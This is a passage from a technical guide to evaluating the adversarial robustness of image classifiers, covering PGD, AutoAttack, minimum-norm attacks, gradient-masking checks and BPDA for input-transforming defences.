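An attack that starts from the original image with step size η = ε/100 needs at least 100 steps to reach the edge of the budget, so a 40-step run gets at most 40% of the way. Larger steps can reach the edge sooner but keep jumping over the best points. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* tested seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε on small-image models, using 1,000 steps each and momentum, which carries part of each move over into the next. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the best attainable value. Running an attack for 1,000 steps is therefore weak evidence that the attack was strong.

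Restarts address the separate problem that the search can end at a local peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images and found that the runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, though they granted that isolated ones might exist.

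Their finding suggests that a few restarts are enough to learn roughly how high the loss can go. They may not be enough to measure robust accuracy, which depends on whether the label changes, because a slightly higher loss can change the label of an image close to the threshold. AutoAttack's designers re-tested 49 defended models and lowered the published robust accuracy of all but one. The designers of that model had attacked it with 180 restarts of a PGD variant at 200 steps each, or up to 36,000 steps per image. That much computation can evidently make up for a crude attack, but few testers could run it on ImageNet.

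### Choosing the loss

Most PGD attacks raise the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the right class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\bigl(\nabla z_i-\nabla z_y\bigr)$$

When the model is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. Scaling the gradient to unit length would fix this in exact arithmetic, but computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which can't represent nonzero magnitudes below about 10⁻⁴⁵.

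If the right class's logit leads all the others by 12, multiplying every logit by ten leaves the model's answers unchanged but raises the lead to 120. The other probabilities fall to around e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵², which the computer stores as zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, so the attack has no direction to rescale.

For one published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.3% clean accuracy, AutoAttack's cross-entropy component left robust accuracy at 79.7%, while a component using a different loss reduced it to 41.2%. Dividing the model's logits by a constant made ordinary PGD with cross-entropy far more effective.

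Carlini and Wagner avoid probabilities by using the difference between logits, $\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. This loss still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. AutoAttack's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale by dividing by a second difference:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the right class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100, or adding 100 to each, leaves it at −0.4.

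To push the image towards a particular wrong class t, the targeted version changes the denominator:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\bigl(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\bigr)}$$

The old denominator would fail whenever the target class had the third-largest logit. With logits of 10, 8, 5 and 3, for example, the loss would be −5/5 = −1, and it would stay at −1 as long as the order of the logits stayed the same. With the new denominator, the loss is −5/6 and can change even when the order doesn't.

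For L2 tests of adversarially trained models, the choice of loss may not matter much. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* found only marginal differences between the three losses on models trained for L2 robustness. A poor choice of loss is a risk with defences that produce extreme logits, and a tester rarely knows in advance which ones do, so running two losses is worth the extra compute.

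### What AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the result doesn't depend on how well the tester tunes them. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the allowed ball, and uses momentum. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
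- The previous checkpoint left the step size alone, and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After each halving, the search restarts from the best point it has found. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early intervals are long so that large steps can explore the whole ball, and the later ones are short so that the search can converge. At ε = 3 the first step size is 6, and eight halvings would reduce it to about 0.02.

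APGD is modestly stronger than well-tuned PGD. Across 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, APGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.0%, against 54.8% for the best fixed-step PGD. With the DLR loss, the figures were 48.5% and 50.5%. When PGD clearly beat APGD, it was mostly on defences whose gradients were misleading anyway, and with a step size of 2ε, which is so large that the search becomes partly random.

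AutoAttack's third component, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary attack), applies the distance formula directly. At each step it treats the model as linear around the current image, so the boundary with a wrong class becomes a flat surface. It finds the point on that surface nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original, then moves to a blend of the two, overshooting slightly. Including the point nearest to the original keeps the total change small. Whenever the model misclassifies the new image, FAB moves it 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

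A final search then moves the best adversarial image closer to the original. If the wrong class leads by 0.2 at the adversarial image and trails by 0.8 at the original, a straight-line estimate puts the boundary 20% of the way back, and FAB tests the image at that point. FAB has no step size to tune, and Croce and Hein prove that rescaling the logits doesn't change its output. On the linear classifier, without the overshoot, it would reach (0.38, 0.34) in one step.

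The last component, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that move the model's scores closer to a misclassification. It is usually the weakest of the four on adversarially trained models, but it still works where gradients are misleading. For example, one CIFAR-10 defence made the classifier's output discontinuous. FAB failed on every image that this model had classified correctly, and the two APGD versions reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%. Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, and all four together reduced it to 18.5%.

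The table lists the number of passes each component uses, counting every forward or backward run of the model as one pass. The totals follow from AutoAttack's settings. The last column shows the results for an adversarially trained ImageNet model with 55.3% clean accuracy, attacked at an L2 budget of 3 on 1,000 images.

| Component | Length of the search | Passes per image, at most | Accuracy left |
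|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 200 | 31.5% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 targets × 100 steps | 1,800 | 28.3% |
| FAB, targeted | 9 targets × 100 steps | about 2,700 | 28.5% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 46.6% |
| All four | | about 9,700 | 28.3% |

On this model, the four attacks combined give the same result as targeted APGD alone, so the other three broke no image that it had missed. Square Attack accounts for more than half of the maximum compute, but on a model like this it is only a precaution.

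AutoAttack stops testing an image as soon as one of its four attacks succeeds, so the average number of passes per image depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues measured averages of 266 to 3,488 passes per image for their ten ImageNet models at ε = 3. The most robust models need the most passes because more of their images go through all four attacks.

### Why targets matter with 1,000 classes

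An untargeted loss pushes the image towards the wrong class with the highest logit, which may not be the class with the nearest boundary. Suppose a husky photograph has "malamute" in second place, with a logit gap of 2 that closes at a rate of 4 per unit of distance. By the formula above, the boundary is about 0.5 away. "Grey wolf" is in third place with a gap of 3, but its gap closes at a rate of 10, so its boundary is 0.3 away. With ε = 0.4, an attack that pushes towards "malamute" can fail on this image when an attack aimed at "grey wolf" would succeed.

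With 999 wrong classes, this has many chances to happen. On the ImageNet model in the table, untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left 30.9% accuracy even with five restarts, while the version with nine targets left 28.3%.

Using targets reduces the computation FAB needs per step on ImageNet. The untargeted form needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which means 1,000 gradients per step. The targeted form compares only the target class with the correct class, so its computation per step doesn't grow with the number of classes.

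AutoAttack targets a sensible shortlist of nine wrong classes, but the nearest decision boundary could belong to any of the other 990. Carlini and Wagner describe targeting every class and keeping the closest result as often more accurate than an untargeted attack, though it takes more compute. On ImageNet, they tried only 100 random targets per image.

### Searching for the shortest change

A minimum-norm attack looks for the shortest change that causes an error, without a fixed budget, and the tester then compares that length with ε. Rony and colleagues point out that this is harder than attacking within a fixed budget. An attack can easily meet a length limit by shrinking the change, but no simple projection can ensure that the model is wrong.

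Carlini and Wagner's attack turns that condition into a penalty. For a target class t, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\!\left(\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t,\;0\right)$$

where the logits are those of the altered image and the constant c sets the weight of the penalty. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh w + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value.

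The hard part is choosing c. On the linear classifier, a change of length t against the gradient costs t² + c·max(1 − 5t, 0). If c is 0.04, the minimum is at t = 0.1, where the classifier is still right. For any c of 0.08 or more, the minimum is at t = 0.2. A very large c would therefore be harmless if the search always found the minimum. In a real network, however, it makes the first steps go towards whichever error looks nearest, regardless of length, and the search finds a longer change than it needed.

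The best value of c also varies between images. Rony and colleagues found that it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on handwritten digits, a factor of 65,536. The attack therefore tries different values of c, and for each one it searches for δ in up to 10,000 steps.

The loss inside the penalty also matters. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on handwritten digits, and the best produced changes about a third as large as those from the worst, cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly used. The gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the original image, so the search needs a huge c to move away from it, but that c is far too large once the image has changed.

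Rony and colleagues' own attack, DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), drops the penalty. It keeps a radius that starts at 1. At each step it moves along the unit-length gradient to update the direction of the change, then rescales the change to exactly the current radius. If the previous image fooled the model, the radius shrinks by 5%, and otherwise it grows by 5%. On the linear classifier, the radius first grows to 1.05 and then shrinks to 0.203 by step 33. After that, the attack moves back and forth across the boundary. One shrink and one growth multiply the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the radius gets slightly closer to 0.2 with every pair of steps.

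Their comparison on ImageNet used 1,000 photographs that an undefended Inception v3 had classified correctly.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Time for 1,000 images | Mean L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, full search for c | 21,309 | 35.5 hours | 0.469 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps, fixed c | 48 | 4.8 minutes | 0.986 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 9.9 minutes | 0.383 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1.6 hours | 0.362 |

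Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, so the full Carlini–Wagner attack needed about 42,600 passes per image. It still found larger perturbations than the 100-step DDN attack, which needed 200 passes. DDN failed on 0.4% of the images, and its mean perturbation size excludes them, but they are too few to explain the difference.

DDN also rounded the image to 256 brightness levels at every step, so an ordinary image file could store even these very short changes.

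*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, a later attack that refines the control of the radius. FMN sets the radius with the distance formula until it finds a first error. On the linear classifier, the first estimate is 1/5 = 0.2, which is exactly right and needs no starting guess. After the first error, the radius shrinks with each success and grows with each failure, by percentages that decline over the run to reduce the oscillation. FMN shrinks a change that is too long but, unlike DDN, never stretches a short one. These refinements made FMN faster and better than its rivals for other norms, but Pintor and colleagues report only comparable results for L2, so an L2 tester has less reason to prefer it.

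ALMA returns to using a penalty but needs no outer search for c. It is named after the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard optimisation technique that adjusts the penalty's weight during the run, raising it while the condition fails and lowering it once the condition holds. Each image therefore gets its own weight in a single run. On the linear classifier, the weight would settle at 0.08, the smallest value of c that worked above.

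In 2026, Scionis and colleagues added APGD_min, a minimum-norm version of APGD. It keeps APGD's momentum and checkpoints but gives each image its own radius, which it sets and adjusts much as FMN does. The step size scales with the radius. When a checkpoint halves the step size, the search resumes from the smallest adversarial change found so far, whereas ordinary APGD resumes from the point with the highest loss. Scionis and colleagues ran every attack in their pool, including this one, for 500 steps, or 1,000 passes per image.

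### Fixed budget or minimum norm

For a claim about a single budget, such as 40% robust accuracy at ε = 2, a fixed-budget attack is the natural first choice. It can use the whole budget from the start and stop as soon as the model misclassifies the image, whereas a minimum-norm attack keeps shrinking perturbations that already fit the budget. This saves many passes on a weak model. Scionis and colleagues found that AutoAttack averaged only 195 passes per image on a CIFAR-10 model that it broke completely.

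Fixed-budget attacks are also better suited than minimum-norm attacks to testing randomised defences. A minimum-norm attack ends beside the decision boundary, where a slightly different random draw can restore the correct prediction. AutoAttack's designers left FAB out of their main tests of randomised models for this reason. A fixed-budget attack that raises the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the image past the boundary, so the error is more likely to survive a new draw.

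A minimum-norm attack is better than a fixed-budget attack for drawing a robustness curve. Suppose the shortest changes it finds for five correctly classified images have lengths of 0.4, 0.9, 1.7, 2.6 and 4.1. One run then gives a robust accuracy of 60% at ε = 1, 40% at ε = 2 and 20% at ε = 3. A fixed-budget attack at ε = 3 typically returns changes about 3 long, from which we can't tell whether a change of length 2 would have worked. Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten budgets for every model to get its curve.

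A test at one budget can include both fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, because a minimum-norm attack that finds a change of length 2.6 also succeeds at ε = 3. AutoAttack does this by adding FAB, a minimum-norm attack, to APGD. There is good reason to include both in L2, since the sets of minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues built matched or beat AutoAttack at its own reference budget on nearly every model.

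### Combining attacks image by image

For minimum-norm attacks, the rule of counting the worst result for each image means keeping the shortest change that any attack found:

$$d(x)=\min_{a}\,d_a(x)$$

Comparing attacks by their average change length can favour the one that breaks fewer images within the budget. Suppose attack A finds changes of length 1.0 and 4.0 on two images, and attack B finds 3.0 and 2.5. A has the lower average, 2.5 against 2.75. But at ε = 3, A breaks one image and B breaks both, while at ε = 2, A breaks one and B breaks neither. Keeping the shorter change for each image gives 1.0 and 2.5, which breaks at least as many images as either attack at every budget.

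Rony and colleagues combined three attacks in this way on an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the model kept 73.0% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner, 69.9% under DDN and 93.1% under DeepFool, an older and simpler attack that also treats the model as linear at each step. Accuracy fell to 67.3% when they used the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. DDN was the strongest of the three, but reporting it alone would have overstated the model's robustness by 2.6 points.

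The attacks should run separately, each from its own starting point. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) contrasts this with chaining, where each attack starts from the previous one's output. Chained changes accumulate and can exceed the budget, so the tester has to keep reducing them.

When attacks are run separately, adding one can never raise the measured robust accuracy of a model without randomness. Liu and colleagues also prove that the returns diminish. If an attack breaks 50 new images when added to a small set of attacks, it breaks at most 50 new images when added to a larger set containing the small one, because the extra attacks may already have broken some of them. They use this to build a set greedily, adding at each stage the attack and number of steps that break the most new images per extra step. On the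 model and images used to build it, the set's success rate is at least 63% of the best possible with the same number of steps.

Scionis and colleagues use a similar greedy method with minimum-norm attacks, measuring gains over the whole robustness curve. Their smallest set of L2 attacks uses 4,000 passes per image: 1,000 for ALMA, 1,600 for APGD_min with two different losses, and 1,400 for PDGD, which updates the image and the penalty weight together. DDN and FMN were also available for L2, but the procedure selected neither because they added too little per pass to what the other three had found. They may still be strong attacks on their own.

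## Checking whether the attack has failed

An image counts as robust whenever the attack fails on it, so a robust accuracy of 60% may come from a robust model or a poor attack. To tell which, the tester has to check the attack as well as the model.

### Gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues say a model exhibits gradient masking when it lacks useful gradients for making adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient doesn't lead to them.

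Rounding a model's scores can be enough to make an attack fail. Suppose the linear classifier s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 has its score rounded to two decimal places. The score then changes in tiny jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves the starting point, even though the nearest error is still about 0.2 away from (0.5, 0.5). An attacker can recover the slope by comparing scores at nearby points. With x₂ = 0.5, the score is 0.97 at x₁ = 0.49 and 1.03 at x₁ = 0.51, which gives the true slope of 3. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about a full network with very finely rounded logits.

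When the design of a defence necessarily masks the gradients, Athalye and colleagues call them obfuscated gradients, which take three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because some step has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary with the random values that the defence draws, so a gradient from one draw is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients typically occur when a defence runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run. If each of 100 runs halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each doubles it, it grows by as much.

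"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) found obfuscated gradients in seven of nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), expectation over transformation (EOT) and a change of variables.

Looking for rounding steps in the code is not enough to rule out gradient masking, because masking can also develop during training without them. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient direction for several CIFAR-10 models. For some models trained on one-step adversarial examples, the loss rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, so a full-length step overshot the peak. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking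 even in fully differentiable models.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients.

The first sign that an attack has failed is that a one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local peak of the loss. In an L2 test, the tester compares PGD with a one-step attack that moves a distance ε along the gradient, using the same images for both. If PGD does worse, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting its loss at each step and trying a smaller step size if the loss doesn't mostly improve.

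The second sign that a white-box attack has failed is that a black-box attack does better, since a white-box attacker could run the black-box attack too. This happened in the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, a CIFAR-10 defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. The defended model kept 80% accuracy under the designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made on a different model. Athalye and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to 30%.

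The tester checks for this sign by running a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on a similar model and tries them on the defended one. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing results image by image, because there should be very few images that only the gradient-free attack breaks. But a weak black-box attack can easily miss the problem. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and gradient-free attacks tend to do badly on randomised models.

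Third, an attack with an unlimited budget should break every image, because the attacker can turn any picture into plain grey or into a picture of something else. For a 224 × 224 image, an L2 budget of 194 is always enough to reach plain grey, and a typical photograph needs only about 90. The tester can remove the projection step from PGD, or keep raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero. The paper introducing one classifier built on a generative model reported attacks on handwritten digits with an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey. Accuracy did not fall to 0%, so the published results already showed that the attacks were inadequate.

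The fourth sign is that random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 random changes, but this test will rarely find anything at small L2 budgets on ImageNet. Even the best of 100,000 random changes moves only about 1% of its length along the gradient, or roughly 0.03 at ε = 3. The shortest adversarial changes that DDN found for an undefended Inception v3 averaged 0.36 in length, so random search would normally fail even on that model.

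Random changes to an image can also succeed because the classifier itself is random. When Tramèr and colleagues tried a few thousand random changes per image on the generative classifier, its accuracy on digits fell below 50%. The classifier drew random values internally and got even unaltered images wrong 5–10% of the time, so repeated attempts were bound to find errors.

*Keep It Real* applies a less compute-intensive control to a defence that compresses images before classification. The control reruns the attack with random noise in place of the defence's gradient. The results were similar, which suggests that the real gradient had given the attack little information.

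Finally, a larger budget should break more images, since a budget of 3 allows every change that a budget of 2 does. To check this, the tester has to run a fixed-budget attack separately at each budget. A curve from one minimum-norm run can't reveal a failed attack this way, because its robust accuracy can never rise with the budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that APGD's success didn't rise steadily with the budget on an ordinary network for reading ballots. Other networks in the paper made such confident predictions that rounding made their gradients zero.

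Gomes's CIFAR-10 results give examples of these signs. The figures are accuracies in per cent at an L∞ budget of 8/255, unless the heading gives another. SPSA is a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope from the model's outputs at random nearby points.

| Model | One step | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
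| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |

Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published variants of adversarial training. Adversarial Interpolation keeps 4% accuracy under an unlimited attack and loses only 3.5 points when the budget doubles, compared with 21.5 for the model trained on PGD examples. Masking is harder to detect in Feature Scatter, because unlimited PGD reduces its accuracy to zero and SPSA beats PGD by only half a point. PGD still overstates its robustness by at least 28.5 points. The model trained with gradient clipping, which caps the gradients used to update its weights, shows none of Athalye and colleagues' signs in these figures, yet AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. Gomes identified it as masked using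 a sign he added, a large gap between a one-step attack and stronger ones. The model keeps 54.0% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 11.5% under PGD.

### Has the search converged?

An attack can also fail with good gradients if it stops too soon. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds on more images. They found that white-box attacks on ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, but mention a case that needed a million. They also suggest checking once, with at least ten random starting points, that the result doesn't change much.

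The loss curve can indicate whether more steps would help. Tramèr and colleagues tested k-winners-take-all, a defence that sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations are kept, so the loss has flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. With 400 PGD steps instead of the designers' 40, the loss fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 nearby points worked much better, reducing accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% on a model that combined the defence with adversarial training.

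### Automatic indicators

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks like these into six automatic indicators.

| Problem | The indicator gives a warning when |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or the code returns an error |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 |
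| Discarded success | An earlier step fooled the model but the final image doesn't |
| Incomplete search | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
| Poor stand-in | The altered image fools the stand-in model but not the real one |
| Stuck search | An attack with no budget limit fails |

The tester runs the first two checks on a few images before the full attack, because attacking thousands of images with useless gradients would be pointless. The next three checks use the results of the attack. If none of them gives a warning and the attack still fails, the tester runs the unlimited attack on a few images.

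PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) had a bug that discarded successful attacks. The code returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Keeping the best image found at any step fixes this.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven small-image defences, using 100 images each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one warning, and fixing the problems reduced robust accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. One defence's accuracy fell from 48% under 10 steps of PGD to zero under 100. An adversarially trained model that also scored 48% triggered no warnings. Most of these defences were already known to have flawed evaluations, so the experiment shows that the indicators recognise known failures but doesn't measure how often they catch new ones.

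The unlimited-attack indicator may also give false alarms. In a further test, it gave warnings for all six robust CIFAR-10 models, and Pintor and colleagues called the published evaluations unreliable. But in Gomes's tests, unlimited PGD reduced one of these models, trained with extra unlabelled images, to 0% accuracy. How an attack handles an unlimited budget can evidently affect the result, so a warning is a reason to examine the attack but doesn't prove that the score at a small budget is wrong.

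The thresholds also need adjusting for ImageNet. At 224 × 224, an L2 distance of 0.001 changes each pixel value by less than a thousandth of a brightness step on average. Pintor and colleagues chose 0.001 to match the step size of their attacks, and an ImageNet tester should likewise match the threshold to the step size of their own.

AutoAttack now includes simpler checks, which print a warning when they detect problems such as randomness or zero gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, flags a model if its accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the three gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this flag can miss flawed evaluations, because finding adversarial examples without gradients, as Square Attack tries to do, is also difficult.

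### Planting a known adversarial example

None of these checks establishes that there was anything for the attack to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, solved this by modifying the model so that an adversarial example definitely exists. For each image, their test works as follows:

1. Make random altered copies, some well inside the budget and one or more exactly at its edge.
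2. Run them through the defended network and record the features that enter its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has only two classes, and train it to separate the inner copies from the edge copies. Skip the image if it can't do so perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified model, starting from the unaltered image.

The new layer puts the unaltered image in the inner class, so every edge copy is an adversarial example within the budget. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images. The tester also runs a random search with about as many tries, because passing is little evidence that an attack works well if random search does equally well.

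Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. In one, the attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced the failure to normalisation layers that kept updating during the attack and so changed the model's behaviour. After they froze these layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test every time. The defence's robust accuracy then fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

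The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. One attack pushed images away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the modified model always classifies the unaltered image correctly. In the other evaluation, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

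Training the new layer on more inner copies or moving its decision boundary closer to the edge copies makes the test harder. But a good attack can fail a test that is too hard, and four of the improved attacks that broke these defences scored below 95%. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random search does much worse. All thirteen defences used L∞ budgets, but the method only requires a way to measure distance, so it should also work for L2.

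### Measuring how useful the gradients are

Gomes treats masking as a matter of degree. One of his two best measures is the cosine similarity between the changes found by a one-step attack and by PGD, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At 8/255, the model trained on PGD examples scored 0.72, Feature Scatter 0.48 and the gradient-clipped model 0.12. His other measure is the average similarity between PGD's successive changes, which falls when the attack keeps changing direction.

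A low value alone isn't enough to show masking, because an ordinary undefended ResNet-18 scored only 0.06. A low value is suspicious when the model also seems robust. The values also depend on the architecture, so the tester needs a trusted robust model of the same type for comparison.

Such measures can reveal masking that accuracy under PGD does not. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) tracked two of them while training models with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. When masking appeared, both measures changed sharply within one pass through the training data, while accuracy under ten-step PGD barely changed.

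Plotting the loss around an image can help too, especially for randomised defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the loss surface was extremely spiky but became much smoother once the random preprocessing was fixed. Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking with the randomness fixed, since an attack that still fails has a problem other than the randomness.

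*DRIFT* (2025) checks a defended ImageNet model by comparing its computed gradient with the measured change in loss along ten random directions per image. The two differed by roughly 0.001 to 0.01, which *DRIFT* takes as evidence against masking. But the median gradient length was 1.67, so the slope along a random direction would typically be about 1.67/388, or 0.004. If the reported differences are absolute, they are about as large as the slope being checked. Measuring along the gradient itself would give a much clearer check. Even perfect agreement would only show that the gradient is right very close to the image. With k-winners-take-all, for example, the gradient is correct on each flat stretch but still doesn't lead to an adversarial example.

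### Why careful evaluations still failed

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence designers who tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They took thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested against adaptive attacks, and broke every one using existing attack techniques.

Many designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Some ran too few steps. Others added so many terms to the loss that it became hard to optimise, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler. The most serious problem was a loss that didn't measure whether the attack had succeeded, so even maximising it perfectly could fail to produce an adversarial example. Convergence checks can't detect this problem, because the attack has maximised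 its loss.

One of the thirteen, a detector called The Odds are Odd, shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. It adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the model's logits shift too far towards another class. It caught adversarial examples from PGD, which had abnormally high confidence, and those from minimum-norm attacks, which were abnormally close to the decision boundary. The designers had also combined PGD with EOT, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the designers' results. Tramèr and colleagues then changed the attack's goal to matching the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The detector's claimed detection rate was 71.4%, but it caught only 17% of the new adversarial examples, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

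Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences, which shows that having tried an adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness. It doesn't show that every defence of the period would fail, because they chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one depends on understanding why a particular defence might stop the usual search. Carlini and colleagues similarly describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest known defences don't.

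People still use the warning signs as a checklist. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) lists all five in a table and marks each as passed. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), on quantum machine learning models, uses four pass-or-fail checks and withholds any robustness claim if one fails. All 50 of its evaluations passed, but each check used a single preselected example. One check requires that the highest loss found so far never falls as the budget grows, which is true by construction. In the separate PGD runs behind those figures, the loss fell at a larger budget in 5 of 40 distinct evaluations. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews this research and automates robustness tests, describes the handling of gradient masking as "still evolving" and finds no single procedure that covers both deterministic and randomised models.

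## Testing defences that transform or randomise the input image

Many defences alter the image before classification, for instance by compressing, smoothing or randomly cropping it. Each defence needs its own adaptive attack, but two techniques are enough for most of them. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) supplies an approximate gradient where the transformation has none, and expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over random samples of the transformation.

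### Attacking through a step without a gradient

Let g be the transformation and f the classifier, so that the defended model computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x\,\ell\bigl(f(g(x))\bigr)=J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_z\,\ell\bigl(f(z)\bigr)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The matrix $J_g$ lists how much each output value of g changes with each input value. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its $J_g$ is zero and the product is zero, even when the classifier's gradient is useful.

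BPDA replaces $J_g$ and leaves the rest alone. Many transformations return an image close to the original, g(x) ≈ x, so the attacker can pretend during the backward pass that g is the identity function. The matrix then drops out:

$$\nabla_x\,\ell\bigl(f(g(x))\bigr)\approx\nabla_z\,\ell\bigl(f(z)\bigr)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In practice, the attacker transforms the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and applies the resulting step to the untransformed one.

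In this example, a defence rounds each coordinate of the input to one decimal place before passing it to the earlier linear classifier, s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5. At (0.6, 0.4) the score is 0.9 and the true gradient through the rounding is zero, so BPDA uses (3, 4), the gradient of s without rounding. A step of length 0.1 against this gradient leads to (0.54, 0.32), which rounds to (0.5, 0.3) and scores 0.2. A second step leads to (0.48, 0.24), which rounds to (0.5, 0.2) and scores −0.2, so the attack succeeds with a change of length 0.2.

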